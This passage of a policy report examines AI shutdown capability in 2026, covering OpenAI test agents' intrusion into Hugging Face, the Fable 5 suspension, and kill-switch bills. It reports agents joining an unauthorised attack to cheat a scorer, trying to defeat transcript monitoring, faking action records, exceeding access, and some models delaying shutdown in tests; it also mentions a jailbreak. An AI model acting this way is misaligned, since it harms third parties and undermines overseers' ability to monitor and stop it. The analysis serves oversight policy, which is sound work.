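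The claim that the agents followed directions is much weaker. They were instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. The investigators used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, and 25 were responding to an assignment from another agent. No human had asked for the attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called it "almost entirely self-directed" in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

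According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They held back from using it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they tried to defeat that check. OpenAI had no such check, so the cheat would have earned full marks. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of the agents' actions. These fakes were small trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, but a shutdown that depends on monitoring would be less reliable if agents got better at faking records.

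The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them, which weakens these findings. The investigators warn that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied. That bias would more likely make the agents look better than worse, so it gives little reason to believe the claim that they were following directions.

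Thierer is right that OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion with better containment. A company should not escape blame because its agents misbehaved in a test it designed, and his argument guards against that. Lawfare sees this danger in OpenAI's first disclosure, which did not describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured test environment. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law. But the agents disregarded a clear instruction, so an operator cannot rely on careful instructions in place of monitoring. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that its models' behaviour was as much at fault as its security.

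### Stopping once they knew

OpenAI took the compromised system offline the day it investigated the July outage, began stopping the tests within six hours of the 19 July alert, and halted the September training run. In each case, it could stop its agents once it knew about the problem and decided to act. For the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the dates show late discovery or disclosure, but little about how well a stop would have worked.

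Almost all the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July and excluded its own response, so Wijk and colleagues did not check how quickly or completely OpenAI stopped the intrusion.

The agents were also relatively easy to stop, because the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Its report describes no agent copying a model elsewhere. The agents did place small programs on Hugging Face's servers, and these programs checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI could cut off the source of those commands, but only Hugging Face could remove the programs.

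OpenAI also does not report that any agent tried to prevent the shutdown. By the afternoon of 19 July some agents had administrator control over part of its infrastructure, and the 956 secrets they had read included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. An agent intent on staying in operation could have tried to disable the tool with those credentials.

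## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, and models that cannot be recalled

On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its commercial model Claude Fable 5 without a licence. The model had been available for three days. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it took the model offline for every customer in the world. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no earlier government action had caused a developer to withdraw a model from general use. Because nobody had lost control of Fable 5, the episode is weak evidence about stopping a system that misbehaves, but much better evidence about how fast a developer can withdraw a model in use and how that affects its users.

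### What the government ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a directive to suspend all access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. In the wording quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Since Anthropic had no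 licence, both versions had the same effect that evening. Neither required Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it shut the models down worldwide because it had no way to restrict access more narrowly.

Commerce cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, though the order covered foreigners from every country.

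The harder legal question is whether letting someone use a hosted model exports anything. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that it would be a considerable stretch for Commerce to argue that access is an export because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the US a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the point. S&P Global (2026)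 reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The two sides also disagree about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and its public statements don't mention any such request. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model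 Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has published more detail than the government, but it ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

### An evening to stop, eighteen days to return

The cut-off times come from the companies' status notices, which two outage trackers copied. IsDown's copy is *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Pingoru's are *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026).

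| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | The letter reaches Anthropic | |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon Web Services says Anthropic has asked it to revoke all access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion, a maker of office software, says it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 hours 43 minutes |
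| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, a web-hosting company, says requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | 19 days |

These times are approximate, because a notice may go up before or after the service answers its last request. The first three and a half hours also include reading the letter and deciding how to comply. Even so, a developer that wanted to obey took a widely used model off its own service in an evening.

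To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic says its commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals of its own. The public can't tell from these accounts which change persuaded the department, or what another developer would have to do to restore a suspended model.

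### What customers lost

Agents that Notion's customers had built to use Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8. At Netlify, requests for Fable 5 failed. Opus 4.8 was available to both companies, so the difference came from how each had set up its software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for the model in places they may have forgotten, such as internal tools, test systems and software that automatically adopts a supplier's newest version.

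The suspension probably did less harm than losing a more established model would. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Even so, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities. After a year of use, more businesses would probably depend on a model, and if the fault lay in something its whole family shared, the older models might have to go offline too.

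A hospital might use an agent to sort test results so that doctors see the urgent ones first. If the agent stops with a clear error message, staff can read the results in order of arrival. If it stops silently, a dangerous potassium level may sit unread in a queue. Replacing it with an older model might keep the queue moving but rank some results wrongly, and nobody would know how often unless the hospital had tested that model. If a telephone network's agent stops while moving traffic around a broken cable, calls could be left on a route that can't carry them. Both operators need a rehearsed way of working without the agent. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress told Lutnick that healthcare and critical infrastructure increasingly use these systems, and asked what criteria he would apply to restore access.

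The government could exempt essential users such as hospitals, as Commerce exempted some partners two weeks into the suspension. Exemptions work when the worry is who has access, but they work badly when the model itself is misbehaving, because a hospital is one of the last places anyone would want to keep using it.

The usual advice is to have a second supplier. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio tells ITPro that organisations should avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warns that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few models. But if a model that handles 30% of all requests disappears, the remaining suppliers need about 43% more capacity to take over its work, so a fallback that would serve one customer well may be overloaded when everyone needs it at once.

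### One command, six places

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the weights were on computers that it or its partners ran. Suppose a developer orders a halt to all use of a model that has copies in six kinds of place.

*The developer's own servers.* The command works here, provided the developer knows everything it is running. OpenAI, in July, did not.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their own cloud platforms. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access, and Amazon's notice appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Shutdown on a partner's platform therefore depends on the partner's agreement. A partner that is bound by a contract and subject to the same government will probably agree, but one in another country might receive conflicting orders.

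The developer's switch stops working when the model runs on a customer's dedicated installation. The US military runs Claude on classified networks, and Newsday reports that Anthropic told an appeals court it cannot manipulate the model once it is deployed there. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a company official who denied that there was any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and said that even updates need approval from the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic had a strong motive to say so, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. But the description is plausible, since a remote command needs a connection that a classified network is designed to block. The Pentagon can still shut down the model on its own networks.

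A fine-tuned derivative is a model made by training an existing one further, often on a customer's own data. A shutdown command works on a derivative that stays on the developer's servers, as long as the developer's records link it to the original, but not on one whose weights the customer holds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, accordingly limited its shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled.

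*Stolen weights.* A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could fit it on a portable drive or copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The developer can cancel a stolen password because a server checks it at every use, but stolen weights run without contacting a server, so the developer cannot cancel them. The police might seize the thief's computers if they can find them.

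The same is true of published weights, except that thousands of people may hold copies lawfully and the developer doesn't know who most of them are. The developer can delete the original file and revoke the licence, but neither removes the copies people already have. It also can't build in a reliable expiry date. Weights are only numbers, so any date check has to be in the program that runs them, and a user can choose a different program. Users can also leave out safeguards like Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate from the model, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

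If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, its new classifier could not have protected those copies. In Anthropic's own tests, other models matched Fable 5 on the reported flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has generally published the weights of its Kimi models. If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from anyone who wanted it.

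The permanence of published weights also has advantages, since anyone who can recall a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have lost access to it on 12 June. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse July's attack after hosted models had refused. A developer may still be liable for harm done by a model it can't recall.

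### Reaching the copies that got away

A government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and to stop a dangerous system on order, because the largest models need many expensive processors at once and most organisations rent them. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was still pending at the end of June. It would let the department control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology, but a duty to find and halt a rogue copy would need separate rules.

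A cloud company can switch off any of its machines without knowing what is on them, but finding one particular model is harder. The company could compare files with a digital fingerprint of the weights, but changing a single number changes the fingerprint. More reliable methods would involve looking at what customers' programs do, including those of hospitals and law firms that handle confidential data. A less intrusive rule would make providers watch only for large amounts of computing, but it would miss small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, has 27 billion weights, which at half a byte each take up 13.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card at home.

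One proposal is to make AI chips that run only while they hold a valid digital licence, which some authority signs and renews. If the authority didn't renew the licence, the chip would stop working. This could prevent people from running stolen or published weights in a private data centre, where no cloud company is involved.

With a 30-day licence, a chip would keep running for 15 days on average after the authority decided to stop it, and July's attack on Hugging Face took less than three days. A one-day licence would cut the average to 12 hours, but then a fault at the licensing authority lasting more than a day would stop every chip that depended on it. Because the licence applies to the chip and not to the model, stopping a rogue agent would also stop a hospital's scan-reading software if it ran on the same chips. Chips already sold have no such lock and will work for years.

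US law does not require licences of this kind. The nearest bill is the Chip Security Act. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, describes it as a kill switch for semiconductors that was gaining support for inclusion in this year's defence bill. Calling it a kill switch overstates the version introduced in 2025, which mainly required exported chips to be able to verify their location. Location checks would help the authorities find smuggled chips, but they raise their own privacy objection, and foreign buyers may suspect that a kill switch will follow.

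The piece is more persuasive about central control. It questions why foreign governments would run American agents if American companies had to keep a remote switch for them, and says that Europe is already developing alternatives. The Fable 5 suspension gives this concern some support, because one department cut off users in every foreign country in an evening, on evidence it had not published. A chip licensing authority would have the same power over models not made by American companies.

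A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few trusted users and then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights later or never. In 2026 companies did this voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June set up a process for developers to cooperate with the government before releasing a model. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Anthropic has promised officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

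Staging ensures that the developer can still shut the model down during the period when people are most likely to discover a serious flaw, though it can't retrieve a copy once the weights are published. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the government ordered the suspension over a new technique three days after launch. Waiting several months before publishing weights therefore seems worthwhile for the most capable models. It is also the least intrusive of the remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect customers' files or lock their chips.

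The main objection to staging is that somebody has to choose the trusted users. Small firms and independent researchers will tend to wait longest, and a government that helps choose can reward its friends. Days before the suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but that the process needed "protective measures against political favoritism" (quoted by Rozenshtein). Staging also fails if a competitor immediately publishes an equally capable model.

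### When attackers hold the switch

An attacker who gains control of a switch that can stop thousands of systems can use it to stop them all. In March 2026 attackers wiped tens of thousands of employees' devices at Stryker, a maker of medical equipment. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company's medical devices still worked but its electronic ordering system was offline, so customers had to order through sales staff. According to an anonymous source cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attackers appear to have used Microsoft Intune, a tool companies use to manage their devices, to command all of them to erase themselves. If so, the attackers did not need to build their own tool for wiping the devices, because Stryker already had one for emergencies such as a stolen laptop.

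The CyberScoop piece compares a kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in it. Stryker is the closer comparison because, as the piece acknowledges, the chip put the privacy of messages at risk, whereas a kill switch puts a system's availability at risk.

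The danger a shutdown mandate adds depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could already turn off Fable 5 on its own servers, as any company can with a service it hosts, so a legal duty to keep that ability would give attackers few new targets. A remote switch for the Pentagon's installation, or for every AI chip, would give them a new way in. A switch would therefore be most dangerous to build for the copies that are hardest to reach.

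Developers can make any switch harder to steal by requiring two people to approve a large shutdown, though this makes the shutdown somewhat slower. If each of two named people answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, independently, both will answer in time in only 81% of emergencies. If any two of five people can approve it, the figure is above 99.9%, and an attacker still has to deceive or compromise two of them. Separate switches for each region would limit how much one theft could stop. Stryker's devices had received an order to erase. A command that only suspends a model does less damage in the wrong hands than one that deletes the weights, because the developer can reverse a suspension.

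## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5 in June 2026 because no US law dealt directly with switching off an AI model. Almost six weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a law. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep a working shutdown capability, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both the Fable 5 episode and the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill's wording fits neither well.

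### Which companies, and which abilities

The U.S. House bill, which Lieu's office published in a version dated 13 July, covers companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that contains one, and offer the system to others through a hosted service or a similar connection. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

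A covered system is one whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The wholesaler in the earlier example would have no duties under the bill, but the company that supplies its model probably would. Amazon, which offered Fable 5 on its own cloud platform, might also have duties if it earned enough from the model. Because the threshold is set in dollars, developers can use more computing power before the bill applies as prices fall. At $2 an hour for each processor, $100 million buys 50 million processor-hours. At $1 an hour, it buys 100 million.

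The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Each company would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider, but not necessarily require, milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A rule requiring the last of these would have helped Netlify's customers in June, when their requests to Fable 5 failed.

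The bill does not expressly require companies to test their switches, whereas EU trading firms must test theirs every year. CISA could perhaps require testing by rule. A technical defect also doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, repair it three weeks later, and owe no penalty.

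### From an order to an appeal

If CISA determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the department could order the company to respond in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The department would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would not get direct access to anyone's servers.

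| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company stops or restricts the system | None in the bill, though an order could set one |
| Company preserves evidence, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Department answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
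| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a company might spend a week offline before getting an answer. An appeals court can normally suspend a government order while it considers the case, but the bill doesn't mention this. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. In June, Anthropic likewise had to satisfy Commerce without a published standard.

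The evidence that a company must preserve includes the model weights, so it cannot comply by deleting them. The department must then verify the company's confirmation, for example by inspecting its records or premises. This verification requirement is one of the bill's most useful provisions. In July, an outside inspector might have found the last running version of OpenAI's research model sooner than the company did.

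Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than either maximum. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would earn more each day than the larger fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which may be a stronger threat to a company that size because defying a judge's order can bring further penalties.

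### Danger alone is not enough

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
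- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires anyone to suffer harm, so the government would not have to wait for a catastrophe, but the incident must already have occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does use the phrase "credible risk", but in its passage on the graduated measures that CISA must consider requiring companies to have ready. CISA could by rule make companies prepare to act on a credible risk, but it could not give the department the power to issue an emergency order on that basis.

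In the Fable 5 case, for example, the government worried about what users might do with a jailbroken model, and neither side claimed that the model had started acting on its own. Officials might argue that a jailbroken model disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", which the bill lists as an example of loss of control. However, researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, probably through testing, and the bill excludes incidents in tests. The department would therefore have struggled to justify an order, but Commerce could still have used export law, which the bill does not change.

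The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, deals with threats more directly. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

By contrast, Lieu's clause on sabotage could cover very minor events. In the ShutdownMod tests, some models asked for more time or carried on after a request to stop. If the wholesaler's agent finished a batch of refunds after such a request, that might count as "interference" with an instruction to shut down. It might not, because shutting down a "covered technology" suggests shutting down the whole model rather than stopping one agent's run. The bill doesn't settle this, and under the wider reading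 a company might have to report thousands of trivial delays. The proportionality requirement wouldn't reduce that reporting, because it limits only what the department can order.

### Applying the bill to Hugging Face

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power.

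A court could decide either way on whether the exclusion covers the attack. The exclusion arguably stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The attack would then count as loss of control, because the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. OpenAI also said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

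CISA could not reliably settle the question by rule, so Congress would have to change the bill's wording. The bill directs CISA to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not of an incident. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agencies that enforce them.

The exclusion affects most of the incidents Lieu cites as reasons for the bill. In *Ted Lieu's office's ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year (2026)*, a record of a television interview on 6 August, he says that advanced models are already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all had such incidents, all during security testing. Some exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a laboratory would have to report every trial in which a model ignored a stop command, and might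 run fewer trials. Congress could avoid this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill is also unclear about whether it covers unreleased models, such as the research model that most of July's agents ran on. If a company must have sold the same system that causes the trouble, the bill doesn't cover that model. It also wouldn't cover Fable 5 until at least 2027, since Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. But if OpenAI qualifies through its older commercial models, the bill arguably covers every system it runs that cost enough to develop, released or not, because the definition of a covered system doesn't mention release or revenue.

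CISA could resolve this uncertainty, because the bill gives it authority over these two definitions and directs it to consider which companies might advance capabilities relevant to national security. It could specify that a company's duties extend to its unreleased models. It could also cover a new developer with a very capable first model and no revenue yet, which the current wording excludes on either reading.

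None of the four required abilities expressly includes halting training. "Shut down" might include it, but the bill describes a covered system as one already "developed", and a half-trained model may not yet have used $100 million of computing. This gap would not have mattered in July, because the agents were taking a test and stopping inference would have stopped them. Stopping inference would also interrupt training in which agents act and learn from the results, like the run OpenAI halted in September, but not the earlier stage, in which a model learns from existing text.

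Even if the bill had applied, the department would probably have learned of the attack too late. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. If the 15 days had begun with the security alert on 27 June, the report would still not have been due until 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Hugging Face could have alerted the department sooner, but it didn't know whose agents they were, so the department would not have known which company to issue an order to.

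### Who decides, and who can object

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill does answer the first question, because the company can act on its own or the department can order it to. The objection about when a shutdown would be justified is stronger, because "interference" and "structured testing" can be read so broadly.

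Adam Thierer told Reason that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He thinks a government switch for any information technology threatens free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of such fears. An order under this bill would affect particular companies' models rather than the whole internet, but many people now use those models to write and look things up.

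The bill's clause on suspending users supports Thierer's worry better than the comparison with the internet does. Companies must be able to suspend a user whom the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's own terms of service. Once a covered incident has occurred, an emergency order may require such a suspension. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the worst abuses. But the bill gives only the company a right to appeal, not the user who loses access or a business that depends on the model. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might not learn what evidence the department had. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

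The best reply to Thierer is that the government has already used such a power without the limits in Lieu's bill. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising Rozenshtein's analysis of the Fable 5 order, notes that the US has demonstrated a kill switch but has no doctrine for when to use it. Commerce issued that order without review by other agencies. The bill would require consultation, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. These limits would be more effective if the bill also prevented the government from using export law to avoid them.

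Without a testing requirement, Thierer's warning about a false baseline of safety is more plausible. But the warning supports a stricter rule as much as it supports no rule, since a company that had to rehearse a shutdown every year would at least know whether its switch worked.

He also compares AI with commercial drones, a market he says China took because of years of US approvals and paperwork. The comparison is loose because Lieu's bill does not require approval before a company releases a model. Lieu's own comparison is with crash-testing cars: "We don't slow down how they build their models." Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. That may be true of cautious customers such as hospitals, but if the market rewarded shutdown capability strongly enough, a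 law would be less necessary.

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a law in principle but raises several problems in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. He calls detection "the real bottleneck", which fits what happened in July. He also asks what happens if a false alarm shuts down a critical system, and warns that attackers could steal the switch or fake an order. The bill directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not require companies to authenticate orders or protect the switch. CISA could cover both in the standards it must publish within 180 days, but they would be voluntary.

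The bill also does not require a company to keep the switch out of the AI system's reach. In July, some of OpenAI's agents gained enough access to attempt something like changing the passwords on their own servers and locking out the people trying to stop them. There is no evidence that an AI has done this to prevent a shutdown, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* treats the idea as science fiction. Requiring a switch that agents with that much access could not disable would cost little.

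Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. When CISA updates the definitions, it must consider how companies make their weights available, so it might try to include these models later. That would require developers to stop copies of their models that they cannot reach.

The bill does not require insurance, and it does not provide compensation for people harmed by an AI system or customers who lose money because of a mistaken order.

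### A button, an inventory and a data-centre switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. He described it as requiring anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch. This arrangement avoids most of Thierer's concerns about misuse, but it depends entirely on the company's judgement. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped its tests on 27 June but decided not to.

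On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

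Paul's objection is a good reason for thresholds like those in Lieu's bill, which would exempt nearly all medical software from direct obligations. But the thresholds would not protect a doctor whose prescription checker ran on a large model that the government had ordered offline.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, focuses on organisations that use AI agents or find them on their networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write guidance for them. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Gottheimer's office, 2026), the guidance would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and runs each one, monitor them, and revoke their access at any time. Sabin reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to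 secure AI agents* (2026) that the guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet it.

An inventory of running agents would help with a weakness that Lieu's bill mostly does not address. If OpenAI had kept a complete list of its running agents in July, its responders could have found the right tests faster. Hugging Face would have benefited less because an intruding agent would not register itself, although its absence from the list might look suspicious.

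Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring licence plates and insurance for cars. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, he says it would put "a driver's license on every AI agent". This overstates the bill's reach, since the standard is largely voluntary, and his office's description of the bill doesn't mention insurance. Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing development, arguing that a pause "does not invent a kill switch" or show how many agents are already on a hospital's network.

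In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and several colleagues backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill in May 2026 that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Unlike an order to a developer, closing a data centre could stop a copy of a model, including an open-weight one, even if the copy's owner is unknown, but it would also stop everything else running there. The power would be of limited use against a model running on servers abroad, even if most of its users were British.

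| Proposal | Who would decide on a stop | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Department of Homeland Security by order | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent is on | Introduced in September 2026, according to its sponsors |
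| British amendment | The government | The bill it would amend was before Parliament in July 2026 |

### Prospects before January

Kennedy's attempt failed, as expected. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance. Paul's objection blocked only the expedited route, so the Senate could still take up the bill through its usual process.

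Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, and from January he will help set the agenda of a Democratic House, which improves the bill's chances if he has to reintroduce it.

AI legislation has some support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that ten members, including Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders on 15 September urging them to advance AI legislation, and cited the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The letter did not commit its signatories to a kill switch. President Trump argued on 14 September that the government already has enough authority over AI companies, so he might veto a bill that passed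 both chambers.

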